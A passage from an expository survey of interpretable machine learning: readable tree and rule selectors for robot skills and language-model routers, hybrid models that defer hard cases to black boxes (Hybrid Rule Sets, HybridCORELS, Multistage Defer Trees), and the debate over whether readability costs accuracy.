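| Kitchen 1 | 3.08 | 2.97 | 3.06 | 3.25 |
| Kitchen 2 | 2.82 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.62 |
| Drawer, slider and lights | 2.77 | 2.10 | 2.42 | 3.00 |
| Office | 1.48 | 1.69 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the last column, the tree does better than the neural selector with unrestricted skills on three of the four tasks, but that tree learned only from the more successful attempts, an advantage the neural selectors didn't have. The tree that copied all the attempts did slightly worse than the same neural selector on three tasks. It still did better than the neural selector with a codebook on all four, so restricting the robot to a few skills seems to hurt performance more than using a tree to choose among them. Results varied a lot from run to run, often by more than these differences.

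The codebook also keeps the tree small. When the researchers trained a tree to imitate the neural system directly, it grew to nearly 1,000 leaves and completed an average of 2.11 subtasks in the first kitchen and none in the office. With the codebook, a tree of depth 3 averaged 3.03 subtasks in the first kitchen, using only the positions of the arm and the objects.

A reader can follow that tree to a result such as "skill 7", but the skills have no names. To find out what they do, Wen and colleagues made the robot repeat one skill at a time and recorded which subtasks it completed. This gives a rough description of each skill, like the one for the branches of an adaptive neural tree. The controller also responds to the robot's state, so the same skill can produce different movements.

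*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names both the tests and the skills. A neural network takes a camera image and assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each concept in a list, such as "bread inside microwave". A tree with at most seven levels tests these values and picks a skill such as "close the microwave", which a separate controller carries out. During training, a large vision-language model labels which concepts are present in each image, but the robot doesn't need that model afterwards.

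The researchers tested the system on four real tasks and measured how much of each one it got through before choosing a wrong skill:

| Task | Vision-language model | Weighted sums of the same concepts | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 43% | 100% | 95% |
| Heating bread | 68% | 80% | 85% |
| Iced cola | 20% | 87% | 95% |
| Brewing coffee | 5% | 18% | 37% |

All three selectors in the table had information from the previous step as well as the current one. The tree beat the vision-language model by a wide margin, but it had been trained on an expert's choices on the same tasks, while the vision-language model chose skills from a task description. The gap therefore doesn't show how much performance is lost by using a readable selector. A neural selector trained on the same choices would be a fairer comparison. The scores measure only the choice of skill, not whether the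 arm carried it out properly. For coffee, the tree's result varied by about 17 points between runs.

The named concepts helped the researchers find a mistake. In one attempt, the robot chose to open the microwave when the bread was already inside. On the path through the tree, "bread inside microwave" had a value of 0.555, just below the threshold of 0.578. When the researchers set the value to 1, the tree chose to close the microwave instead. So a person can trace a bad choice to a misread image and correct it without retraining anything. The tree can't show why the network misread the image, or how the controller moves the arm.

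### Readable routers for language models

Companies that offer AI services often have several language models with different prices and strengths, and a router sends each request to one of them. Many large language models also contain a mixture of experts, but its gate routes small pieces of text within a single model. Most routers use a neural network to turn the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text, and choose a model based on it. Three recent systems make different parts of this process readable.

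*vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that people write by hand. The router first checks a request for up to 13 kinds of signal, such as its language, length and subject. Each rule combines signals with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a rule might apply to requests in English that concern computer science or contain a maths keyword, unless they are very long. Every rule has a priority, and by default the router applies the matching rule with the highest priority, so the rules are in effect a rule list.

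The rules are easy to audit, but they don't make the whole decision readable. Nine of the 13 signals come from neural models, including the request's subject and difficulty. A rule can also allow several language models, and another algorithm then chooses among them. The decision is fully readable only if the rule uses simple signals and allows one model, such as a rule that sends all free accounts to the same cheap model.

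A rule can set useful limits even when another algorithm makes the final choice. If a hospital allows only models on its own computers for medical requests, no later step can send those requests elsewhere. The rule can still fail if the network that detects medical requests misses one. Liu and colleagues say that large-scale comparisons of routing quality are still in preparation, so nobody knows yet how much accuracy is lost by using these rules instead of an embedding-based router.

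*Routing Without Embeddings* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the embedding with 128 regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. A pattern that counts digits, for instance, gives "Add 17 and 8." a value of 3. The researchers started with 16,384 features of a language model's internal activity and grouped related ones into 128 families. Another language model then wrote and revised a pattern for each family so that the pattern's value would rise and fall with the family's activity across thousands of documents.

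Routing with the patterns was about as accurate as routing with the best embedding, averaging 76.43% across four benchmarks against 76.41%. Always using the best single language model on each benchmark gave 73.50%. At least one embedding beat the patterns on three of the benchmarks, but the patterns won clearly on the fourth, which evened out the averages. The pattern-based router took 2.2 milliseconds on a CPU, while a router with a small embedding model took 19.5 milliseconds on a GPU.

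This router's features are readable, but its model is not. A large ensemble of randomized trees turns the 128 values into a predicted score for each language model. A single short tree over the same values would be readable, but the 76.43% result came from the ensemble.

The patterns measure surface properties such as digits, accents and short lines, and Lu and colleagues found that these often reveal which dataset a question came from. A router can therefore do well on a benchmark partly by recognising a question's source and choosing a model that is good at questions from that source. Routing this way might work less well on requests from real users, and it would have been harder to notice with embeddings alone.

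*Routesplain* (Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) routes requests about software to one of 16 language models. One network turns the embedding of a request into named concepts, such as its programming language, subject and difficulty. A second network uses only those concepts to pick the model. Across eight kinds of task, Routesplain was at least as accurate as the embedding-based routers in the comparison, including a neural network that used the same embeddings directly.

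Here, too, people can read the features but can't follow how the router decides, because neural networks both detect the concepts and choose the model. A user can still change a concept and see the effect. When the researchers changed the programming language, the chance of choosing one of the best models for the new language rose by 37 percentage points. Replacing the predicted difficulty with the true value improved accuracy by 4.05 points, which shows that difficulty prediction is the part of the router that most needs work.

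Štorek and colleagues define the difficulty concepts by the share of language models that failed on a request, so "difficult" means that the first network predicts many models will fail. The user doesn't learn what is hard about the request. Much of the assessment of which models can cope therefore happens before the second network makes its choice.

### What a route explains

A route shows which network made a diagnosis but not why the network made it, as the earlier example of the reversed network showed. The route may still predict the diagnosis quite well. Suppose the networks diagnose pneumonia in 20 of the 25 patients over 60, 10 of the 15 younger patients with fever, and 3 of the other 60 patients. Someone who knows only the routes could guess the most common diagnosis in each leaf and match the networks for 87 of the 100 patients. These guesses wouldn't explain the diagnoses, and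 some would be wrong, including those for the five patients over 60 in whom the network didn't diagnose pneumonia.

Running the other networks on the same patient is a better test of whether the route matters. If all three networks agree, the route made no difference to the diagnosis. For movie reviews, the published accuracies limit how often routing could have changed the answer. BERT alone was wrong on about 7.2% of reviews, and the routed system on about 6.5%. On a yes-or-no question, the two can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so routing gave a different answer from BERT alone on at most about 13.7% of reviews.

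Sometimes a route does determine the answer. In one of the hospital trees that Bertsimas and Peroni describe, a leaf chooses a boosted-tree model only when that model's predicted probability of survival is close to 1. Anyone who sees the route knows the prediction, but only because the tree has tested the black-box model's output, and the doctor still doesn't know why the model predicts survival.

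As with the hurricane tree, a reader can follow the whole answer when the chosen expert is readable too. If the projectile tree picks the formula without air resistance, an engineer can check that the drag is low and then work out the distance by hand. If it picks the neural network, the engineer knows only that neither formula was reliable enough in that region.

Even when the experts are black boxes, an auditor can use the tree to see who gets which model and compare error rates between the groups. In the hospital data, the rule for rejecting cases shows that some elderly patients get no prediction. The hospital could then plan for a doctor to assess these patients, or look for a model that works better for them.

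## Trees and rule lists that decide when to use the network at all

Researchers call a system like the one in the clinic's third job a hybrid model. Its readable part answers the inputs it covers and passes the rest to a black box. Coverage can range from 0%, where the network answers everything, to 100%, where the tree does. People who build hybrids look for a point in between where the tree answers many inputs with little loss of accuracy.

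A hybrid needs a readable rule for deferring, whereas learning to reject and learning to defer do not. Suppose the clinic ran its network on every patient and sent those with a predicted pneumonia probability between 0.3 and 0.7 to a doctor. Nobody at the desk could tell who would see the doctor until the network had run. With the clinic's tree, the nurse can tell from age and temperature alone which patients the network will diagnose.

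### Rules for yes, rules for no, and a black box for the rest

An early method of this kind, Hybrid Rule Sets, comes from Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*. It has a set of positive rules and a set of negative rules. If an input matches any positive rule, the answer is yes. If it matches no positive rule but at least one negative rule, the answer is no. Everything else goes to the black box. Wang gives this example for heart disease:

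- The answer is "heart disease" if the patient is under 35 with a maximum heart rate of at least 178, or has cholesterol of at least 234, an abnormal heart scan and at least one marked blood vessel.
- Otherwise, the answer is "no heart disease" if the patient is over 40 and isn't in chest-pain category 4.
- Otherwise, the black box answers.

A doctor could question the first rule straight away, since healthy people under 35 often reach 178 beats per minute when they exercise hard. Finding the same pattern inside a black box would take much more work.

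Wang's software looks for the rules that minimize

$$\text{error rate} + \theta_1 \cdot (\text{number of rules}) - \theta_2 \cdot \text{coverage},$$

where the error rate is that of the whole system. If $\theta_2$ is 0.1, covering ten more cases in every 100 is worth one extra error. The search starts with no rules, so the black box answers everything, and then adds or removes one rule at a time. It sometimes accepts a change that makes the score worse, so that it doesn't get stuck, but does this less often as the search goes on. The software needs only the black box's predictions on the training cases. When the black box gets a case wrong, the software can add a rule that covers the case and corrects the mistake.

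Wang then measured how much coverage the rules could reach without making the system less accurate than the black box alone:

| Task | Black box | Its accuracy | Coverage at no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile delinquency | Random forest | 91% | 82% |
| Credit card default | Random forest | 82% | 91% |
| Reoffending after prison | Random forest | 73% | 82% |
| Hospital readmission of diabetics | Random forest | 64% | 10% |
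| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | Neural network | 76% | 43% |

There were few rules, with at most four on the tasks that used a random forest. For delinquency, a single rule with three conditions covered 78% of the children when the black box was boosted trees. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Wang seems to have picked the highest coverage from many models by looking at their test results.

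For the Yelp reviews, the system checks first for positive words, such as "delicious" and "good", and then for negative ones, such as "bland" and "wasnt". A review that says the food "wasnt good" therefore counts as positive. The network learned from only about 800 reviews and was wrong on nearly a quarter of the test reviews, so simple word lists could match its accuracy on many of them. With a better network, the word lists could probably handle fewer reviews without losing accuracy.

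Wang's other test with a neural network shows how much accuracy can fall when rules handle more of the cases. The network predicted whether an online appeal for medical costs would raise less than 10% of its target. It used a week of daily data, such as donations and page views, and was right 96% of the time. The rules could use only what was known on launch day. One hybrid covered 82% of appeals with seven rules, but its accuracy was 77%.

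The network can have made at most 4 errors per 100 appeals, so it got 14 to 18 of the 18 deferred appeals right. The rules must then have been right on 59 to 63 of the other 82, or 72–77%, while the network would have been right on at least 78 of those 82. The benefit of using the rules is that most people who launch an appeal get a prediction on the first day and can look for money elsewhere.

The rules also look doubtful. As printed, one predicts failure for every appeal launched before the 18th of the month. Another predicts failure for certain appeals launched before the 6th, which the first rule already covers. A reader would want to know why the date matters so much before relying on either.

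*Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) adds a version whose readable part is a linear model instead of rules. The linear model decides by comparing a weighted sum of features with thresholds. Like Hybrid Rule Sets, this version works with any black box without altering it, so a company that can see only a confidential model's predictions could still use it.

### Letting the user choose

In Hybrid Rule Sets, training determines which inputs go to the black box. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) leaves that choice to the user. Its companion rule list puts the most accurate rules first. Whenever an input matches a rule, the user can take the rule's answer or use the black box's.

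They illustrate this with a list for judging credit. A bank that uses only the black box explains none of its decisions. With the first rule, it explains 40% of them and loses 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. With two rules, it explains 70% and loses 0.3 points. With the whole list, it explains all of them and loses 2.8 points. Most banks would probably stop after the second rule, since explaining the last 30% loses another 2.5 points.

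Because the software can't know where each user will stop, it tries to make the list good at every level of coverage. If $c_m$ is the coverage of the first $m$ rules and $a_m$ is the accuracy of the system that uses them, it maximizes the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage,

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} (c_m - c_{m-1})\,\frac{a_{m-1} + a_m}{2},$$

minus a penalty for each rule. This area is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. In the credit example, it is 0.58 points below the black box's accuracy, and 0.47 of those points come from the last 30% of cases.

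A list trained on the delinquency data has the same shape. It shows the accuracy of each rule next to that of the black box on the same children:

| Rule | Children covered | Rule's accuracy | Black box's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Using the first rule would not lower the system's accuracy. Using all four would lower it by about 1.1 points. Nearly half of that loss comes from the fourth rule, which covers very few children and is hardly better than chance. A table like this is useful even to someone who never reads the rules' conditions, because it shows where the black box improves on the rules.

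Pan and colleagues compared their companion lists with two kinds of rule list that other software had trained without information about the black box. Using that information in training helped slightly. With a random forest as the black box, the companion lists had the largest area on seven of eight datasets, but usually by no more than two points.

Pan and colleagues also asked 154 people, mostly computer science and business students, to choose between a rule and a black box after seeing the estimated accuracy of each. About 80% would use the rule if it was up to 4% less accurate than the black box. At 5%, roughly another fifth switched to the black box, but at least 30% still preferred the rule when it was 25% less accurate. Pan and colleagues conclude that users should decide for themselves because their preferences differ so much. However, the participants had nothing at stake, and a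 patient waiting for a diagnosis might be less willing to give up accuracy.

When users choose between the rule and the black box, two applicants who match the same rule can get different answers, because one loan officer may follow the rule while another uses the black box. The rule alone is then no longer enough to explain a decision. An officer who sees both answers could also pick whichever one suits them. A bank could avoid both problems by choosing one stopping point for everyone, which would turn the companion list into an ordinary hybrid.

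### Provably optimal rule lists

Both methods search partly at random, so two runs with the same settings can produce different coverage. In tests by Ferry and colleagues, half of the runs on data about reoffending produced no companion list with coverage between 50% and about 75%, so a user who wanted at least 50% had to accept about 75%. With Hybrid Rule Sets, coverage on census data jumped from 0 to about 50% when the reward for coverage rose past a certain point.

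Their own method, HybridCORELS, lets the user set a minimum coverage and then finds the best rule list that meets it. Suppose there are $N$ training cases. A list $r$ with $|r|$ rules covers $N_r$ of them and makes $E_r$ errors there. The black box answers the other $N_b$ cases and makes $E_b$ errors. HybridCORELS minimizes

$$\frac{E_r + E_b}{N} + \lambda\,|r| + \beta\,\frac{N_b}{N} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \frac{N_r}{N} \ge c_{\min}.$$

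The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the list short, and $c_{\min}$ is the minimum coverage. Ferry and colleagues set $\beta$ below $1/N$, so that even deferring every case would be penalized less than one error. The $\beta$ term only breaks ties between lists that are otherwise equally good.

Setting a minimum coverage can also find some hybrids that can't be found with a penalty. Schwartz and colleagues built a seven-point dataset where one of the best trade-offs between errors and deferral isn't the best choice at any penalty.

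HybridCORELS builds on CORELS, an earlier program for finding optimal rule lists. It starts with an empty list and considers adding each possible rule, then each possible second rule, and so on. There are far too many lists to check individually, so it calculates how good a list's extensions could be and skips them if even the best wouldn't be good enough.

Suppose a list with two rules makes 50 errors on 1,000 training cases, and another 10 errors are unavoidable because some identical inputs have different labels. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, any longer list that starts with those two rules must score at least 0.063, with 0.06 from errors and 0.003 from having at least three rules. If the software has already found a list that scores 0.062, it can ignore all of these extensions without missing the best list.

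Finding the best rule list is hard in theory, but exact searches of this general kind have become much more practical. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that better algorithms and hardware have made the leading programs for one common class of such problems between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s.

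The list is "optimal" only in the sense that it is the best for the training data, given the black box's predictions and a set of at most 300 candidate rules that other software prepared. A different set of rules could lead to a better list, and the best list for the training data may not be the best for new cases. The guarantee also requires the search to finish, and Ferry and colleagues stopped each search after an hour.

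In one example, HybridCORELS uses four rules to predict whether people in Texas have a job. The rules predict no job for older women and older people born in the country, and a job for a householder or householder's spouse with no disability. They cover 73.0% of people, and the whole system is right 73.7% of the time. On this dataset and the census income data, Ferry and colleagues reached about 70% coverage with no loss of accuracy. All of their black boxes were tree ensembles.

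#### What the theory says about coverage

Ferry and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the probability that a hybrid with no errors on its training data will have an error rate above a chosen level on new data. The bound depends on the number of training cases, the coverage, and the number of possible models for the readable part and for the black box. It assumes that a perfect hybrid exists and, in its more useful form, that the builder already knows which inputs the readable part should cover.

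The readable part and the black box share the training cases. A family of small trees contains relatively few models, so a modest number of cases is enough to rule out the bad ones. A family of complex models contains many more, and some of them will fit a small number of cases by luck. The black box has too few cases to learn from when the readable part covers nearly everything, and there are too few cases to check the readable part when it covers almost nothing. The limit on error is lowest at a level of coverage between these extremes, which Ferry and colleagues call a "sweet spot". This level is lower when the black box is more complex and higher when there is more data.

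This doesn't prove that a hybrid will beat a black box used alone. At 0% coverage, the theorem's upper bound is always above 1, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Standard theory gives a useful bound for a black box trained alone on enough data, so the rise at that end of the curve comes from how the proof handles a component that receives no data. Ferry and colleagues warn that the theorem's bound is loose and that the coverage levels where it is lowest don't predict the best coverage in practice.

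In one experiment, on data about reoffending, some hybrids were more accurate on new cases than the black box alone. One hybrid used three rules about age and earlier crimes, which covered 42.7% of people, and left the rest to a random forest. This hybrid was right 68.1% of the time. It came from a version of HybridCORELS that fits the rule list before the black box. The improvement didn't appear on the other two datasets, so builders should try several levels of coverage instead of expecting a gain.

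### A leaf labelled "defer"

A decision tree can make the same choice at its leaves. In a defer tree, each leaf has either an answer or the label "defer", which sends every case in that leaf to the black box. Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, train such trees to minimize

$$\tau \cdot (\text{number of splits}) + \text{errors} + \eta \cdot (\text{number of deferred cases}),$$

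where the errors are those of the whole system, $\tau$ is the penalty for each split and $\eta$ is the penalty for each deferred case. (Their full version can also give some cases more weight than others.)

Deciding whether a single leaf should use the black box takes simple arithmetic. Suppose the leaf holds 100 cases. Giving them all the most common label gets 80 right, while the black box gets 95 right.

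| Choice | Errors | Penalty for deferral | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the most common label | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Defer, with $\eta = 0.1$ | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Defer, with $\eta = 0.2$ | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The leaf defers at a penalty of 0.1 and answers at 0.2. The two choices are equally good at 0.15, the gap between the black box's accuracy and the leaf's. In general, a leaf defers when the black box is more accurate there by more than the penalty $\eta$. Schwartz and colleagues use the same rule to add deferral to a tree already grown with ordinary software.

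A clinic's staff could therefore discuss the penalty without knowing any machine learning. Setting it to 0.1 means accepting up to one extra mistake for every ten patients who get an explainable answer. In the clinic's no-fever leaf, the tree makes 3 errors on 60 patients and the network would make 2, so that leaf would defer to the network only if the penalty were below 1/60, or about 0.017.

The calculation requires an estimate of the black box's accuracy on cases it wasn't trained on. If it got 95 of 100 cases right because it had trained on them, it might get only 85 of 100 new ones right. With a deferral penalty of 0.1, the loss from deferring would then be 25 instead of 15, and the leaf's own prediction would have been the better choice. Heile and colleagues warn that a hybrid can end up deferring mostly in regions where the black box has memorised its training data, because a simple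 model can't match its accuracy there.

### Why a second tree can help

Some deferred cases might still have a simple answer, so it is tempting to keep growing the tree at the leaves that defer. But if the tree is already optimal, this can't improve its score. Heile and colleagues prove that a subtree that gave the same answers as the black box on $n$ deferred cases would need at least

$$1 + \frac{\eta\, n}{\tau}$$

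leaves. With 100 cases, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 4$, that is at least four leaves, and the penalties for the extra splits would use up everything saved by not deferring.

A Multistage Defer Tree instead adds a second tree, trained on the cases that the first one defers. The second tree can also answer or defer, and cases that the last tree defers go to the black box. Adding a second tree can help even when growing the first one further can't, because the second tree handles cases from several leaves together.

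Suppose two leaves of the first tree each defer 50 cases, and the black box makes 2 errors in each. With $\eta = 0.1$, each leaf costs 2 for errors and 5 for deferring, so the two cost 14 in total. One more question, perhaps about blood oxygen, would let the tree classify all 100 cases with 4 errors per leaf. If $\tau$ is 4, adding this question to both leaves would cost 8 for errors and 8 for the two splits, or 16, so deferring is better for the first tree. The second tree needs the question only once, so it would cost 8 for errors and 4 for one split, or 12. This is lower than the cost of deferring, and the system can explain all 100 answers.

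In practice, Heile and colleagues use a fast search that comes close to the best tree but isn't guaranteed to find it, so a later tree can also pick up improvements an earlier one missed. At each stage, they refit the black box with more weight on the deferred cases and those near them. Training stops when no cases are left to defer, when a new tree doesn't reduce the number of deferred cases, or when the maximum number of trees is reached.

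The result stays fairly readable because each leaf that gives an answer becomes one rule in an equivalent rule list, and no rule has more conditions than the depth of its tree. To see the full reason for an answer from the second tree, a reader also has to follow the path that led the first tree to defer. In an example that predicts whether demand for rental bikes will be above the median, the two trees have 13 leaves in total. Two leaves of the first tree pass cases to the second tree, and three leaves of the second tree pass cases to the black box.

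### How well the multistage trees work

Heile and colleagues tested the method on 25 datasets of 108 to about 54,000 cases each. The black box was XGBoost, a program that builds a large ensemble of boosted trees. The multistage trees came within two percentage points of XGBoost's accuracy on every dataset while deferring at most about 40% of cases. None of the earlier hybrid methods in the comparison could do that without deferring most cases.

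The table gives selected results when the trees could defer at most 25% of cases. They often deferred fewer:

| Task | Single tree, no deferral | Multistage trees | XGBoost | Cases deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High demand for rental bikes | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 15% |
| California housing | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 21% |
| Phishing websites | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 19% |
| Wine quality | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% | 20% |
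| Income above $50,000 | 86.0% | 86.7% | 87.0% | 22% |
| Rl, a dataset from a machine-learning contest | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% | 14% |

On wine quality, the trees closed about 85% of the gap between the single tree and XGBoost while making the predictions for four in five cases. On Rl, they closed only about half the gap and remained three points behind XGBoost.

A single tree that never deferred was already within two points of XGBoost on 17 of the 25 datasets, so the result for all 25 is less impressive than it sounds. On the other eight, the multistage trees got within about 1.2 points on every dataset except Rl while deferring at most 25% of cases. That is still a strong result, because these are the datasets where people would otherwise have a reason to use a black box for every case.

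The comparison with HybridCORELS is somewhat uneven. For technical reasons, its version of XGBoost could use only the features prepared for the rule list, and each search had a ten-minute limit. Part of HybridCORELS's disadvantage may come from these restrictions rather than from using rules instead of trees.

The multistage trees are also short enough to follow. When Heile and colleagues allowed up to half of the cases to be deferred, the trees needed an average of at most 7.5 questions per case to stay within two points of XGBoost. By comparison, the original XGBoost model for the income data used about 5,500 questions for each deferred case.

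Cases that reach the black box are much more likely to get a wrong answer than those the tree handles. Heile and colleagues tested a single defer tree on phishing websites and measured an error rate of 0.7% where the tree answered and 11.8% where it deferred. For wine quality, the rates were 4.7% and 19.5%. The tree keeps the easy cases and passes on the hard ones, so the black box isn't necessarily at fault. But people whose cases are deferred get an answer that is unexplained and less reliable, and they can't see this from the system's overall accuracy. A clinic using such a system should report the two error rates separately and have a doctor check the deferred patients first.

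### What carries over to neural networks

XGBoost is a tree ensemble, so these experiments don't directly show how well the method would work with a neural network as the black box. The rule for when a leaf defers would be the same, because it depends only on how many cases the black box gets right. Heile and colleagues note that their method works with any black box that they can train and get predictions from.

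The amount of deferral could be quite different on other kinds of data. It depends on how much better the black box is than a short tree in each region, and all 25 datasets are tables with features that a tree can test directly. A tree that tests single pixels could classify few photographs accurately, so nearly all would go to the network. The bird classifier from Schwartz and colleagues avoids this by using a network to detect concepts first.

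Training would also be slow for a large network, because the method of Heile and colleagues refits the black box at every stage. This is practical for XGBoost, where the whole process took about two minutes on average. A builder could instead keep one trained network and fit only the trees, as Wang did with rules. Wang's two experiments are the most direct evidence here about hybrids with neural networks. The rules covered 43% of the Yelp reviews without lowering accuracy, but covering 82% of the medical appeals lowered it from 96% to 77%.

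## How much accuracy a readable selector costs

Wang's results for the Yelp reviews and the medical appeals each describe one hybrid, and another set of rules might have covered more cases or made fewer errors. To find out what readability costs, a builder needs the accuracy-coverage frontier, which is the best accuracy that any hybrid of a given kind can reach at each level of coverage:

$$A(c) = \max\{\text{accuracy}(f) : \text{coverage}(f) \ge c\}.$$

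Here $f$ ranges over all allowed hybrids, such as every tree with up to eight leaves combined with one fixed network. The frontier never rises as $c$ grows, because fewer hybrids meet a stricter requirement.

The clinic's tree gives three points on a plot of accuracy against coverage. The network alone makes 6 errors per 100 patients, so accuracy is 94% at zero coverage. When the tree answers for the 60 patients in the no-fever leaf, accuracy is 93%. If it also answered "pneumonia" for the other 40, of whom 30 have the disease, there would be 13 errors in total, or 87% accuracy at full coverage. Accuracy therefore falls by one percentage point when the tree covers the first 60 patients and would fall by six more if it covered the other 40.

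Selectors that choose panels have a similar curve, but with the cost of the features instead of coverage. For example, TREACT's trees are only modestly less accurate than the neural planner at forecasting drinking for the same cost.

### Why one penalty can't reach every point

Builders usually search for hybrids in one of two ways. Let $R(f)$ be the error rate of the whole hybrid and $U(f)$ the share of cases it defers. Schwartz and colleagues define a constrained problem, which sets a cap $t$ on deferral, and a penalized problem, which charges $\lambda$ for each deferred case:

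$$\min_f R(f) \ \text{ subject to } \ U(f) \le t \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_f \big(R(f) + \lambda\, U(f)\big).$$

Varying the cap traces the whole frontier, while varying the penalty can miss parts of it. Their seven-case dataset, mentioned earlier, shows why. Each case has two yes-or-no features, and the label is "yes" when the features agree. The tree may split on only one feature, and the black box is always right. The tree then misclassifies one of the three cases in one branch and two of the four in the other.

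| Choice | Cases deferred | Errors | Errors plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in both branches | 0 | 3 | $3$ |
| Defer the branch with three cases | 3 | 2 | $2 + 3\lambda$ |
| Defer the branch with four cases | 4 | 1 | $1 + 4\lambda$ |
| Defer everything | 7 | 0 | $7\lambda$ |

With a cap of three deferred cases, deferring the smaller branch is the best choice, but no penalty $\lambda$ selects it. Its penalized objective is no higher than that of answering everything only if $\lambda$ is at most 1/3, and no higher than that of deferring the larger branch only if $\lambda$ is at least 1. Someone who searched with penalties and could defer at most three cases would therefore end up with three errors instead of two, a loss of 14 percentage points in accuracy.

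On a graph of errors against deferral, the missing choice lies above the straight line between "answer in both branches" and "defer the branch with four cases". A penalty can yield only choices at the corners of the lower convex hull, which is the lower boundary that such lines form.

Larger versions of the example bring the loss close to 25 points, but the loss is much smaller on real data. Schwartz and colleagues took trees that ordinary software had grown on 13 datasets and chose which leaves should defer, once with a penalty and once with an exact cap. Using the cap instead of the penalty improved accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average, so a penalty is a reasonable shortcut when the constrained problem takes too long to solve.

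### The dispute over whether readability costs accuracy

Leo Breiman, co-inventor of CART, wrote in 2001 that accurate prediction generally needs complex models. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman was wrong about most noisy tabular datasets, where two cases with the same features can have different outcomes. For example, only one of two similar prisoners may reoffend after release.

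The argument uses Breiman's own observation that many different models often predict about equally well. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a small margin $\theta$ of the best model's error. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large set guarantees that a simpler, accurate model exists.

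*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why noise should make the set large. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 of 100 cases, and then someone flips 20% of the labels at random. Two of the errors become correct and 18 correct answers become errors, so the model is now wrong on 26. The variance of its loss rises from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 0.19. Performance on the training cases then predicts performance on new cases less reliably, especially for complex models, because they can fit the noise. An analyst who checks models on held-out data will then choose a simpler kind of model.

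Experiments support these steps. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, checks on held-out data led them to choose shallower trees. On 14 datasets, they also found that a larger share of possible trees came close to the best when the trees were shallow. But this second result compares small trees with the best small tree, which could be worse than a black box, so the case for small trees depends on their doing well on held-out data. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the link between noise and the number of good models is mostly experimental, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concedes that it is easy to construct datasets with very few good models.

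Rudin also gives practical examples. Her team found that boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression at predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes from very noisy records. Bruce Hoadley, a credit-scoring specialist at Fair Isaac, told Breiman that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) add the example of COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to predict reoffending. It can require more than 130 variables but seems no more accurate than a very sparse tree that uses only a couple.

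These examples don't show how much accuracy a short tree loses, because Rudin's simple models include generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, and trees that software has optimized as a whole. Rudin agrees with Breiman that CART's trees often predict less well, because CART picks one split at a time. Rudin and colleagues call the choice between accuracy and interpretability a false dichotomy, but they concede that shrinking a model nearly always loses some accuracy, especially when the model becomes very small. Models that small include trees that a nurse can apply at a desk.

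Single trees are less accurate than XGBoost on some datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares the two on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes missed cases and false alarms and gives every class equal weight. The trees scored 0.015 lower on one dataset (0.735 against 0.750) and 0.190 lower on another (0.448 against 0.638).

Optimizing the tree doesn't always close the accuracy gap. In tests on 28 datasets, *TT-Sparse* (2026) found that a program for optimal sparse trees often produced the simplest rules but frequently lost accuracy. In the same tests, short rule sets from a different method were competitive with TabM, a leading neural network for tabular data, on seven datasets that included credit default, reoffending, diabetes and heart disease. This supports Rudin, who expects simple models to do well on outcomes like these, which are hard for any model to predict.

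Other comparisons found small losses in accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one on 16 drug research tasks, in which ensembles beat decision trees and decision lists by a limited margin.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Rudin doesn't extend the claim about sparse models to images and language, where the input usually determines the label and neural networks dominate. Few people would deny that a good readable model can be as accurate as a black box on many noisy tabular datasets, but it is hard to know in advance which readable model will be. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For classification, no method was consistently best, and the usual measures of a dataset's complexity didn't predict which would do best. They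 didn't test black boxes, so builders still have to measure the accuracy gap on their own data.

### Frontiers for rules and linear models

Wang and Lin, in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, drew frontiers for their two kinds of hybrid, one with rules and one with a linear model. They used four tables of data, with random forests, AdaBoost and XGBoost as the black boxes. All three are ensembles of trees. The table compares the best black box with the best tree of fewer than 30 leaves, and describes the curve between them:

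| Task | Best black box | Best small tree | Accuracy as coverage grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 86.2% | 85.0% | Nearly flat up to 50% coverage |
| Juvenile delinquency | 90.4% | 88.6% | Rises slightly up to 80%, then drops quickly |
| Accepting a coupon while driving | 77.4% | 67.8% | Falls steadily |
| Being frisked by police | 70.2% | 67.9% | Falls steadily |

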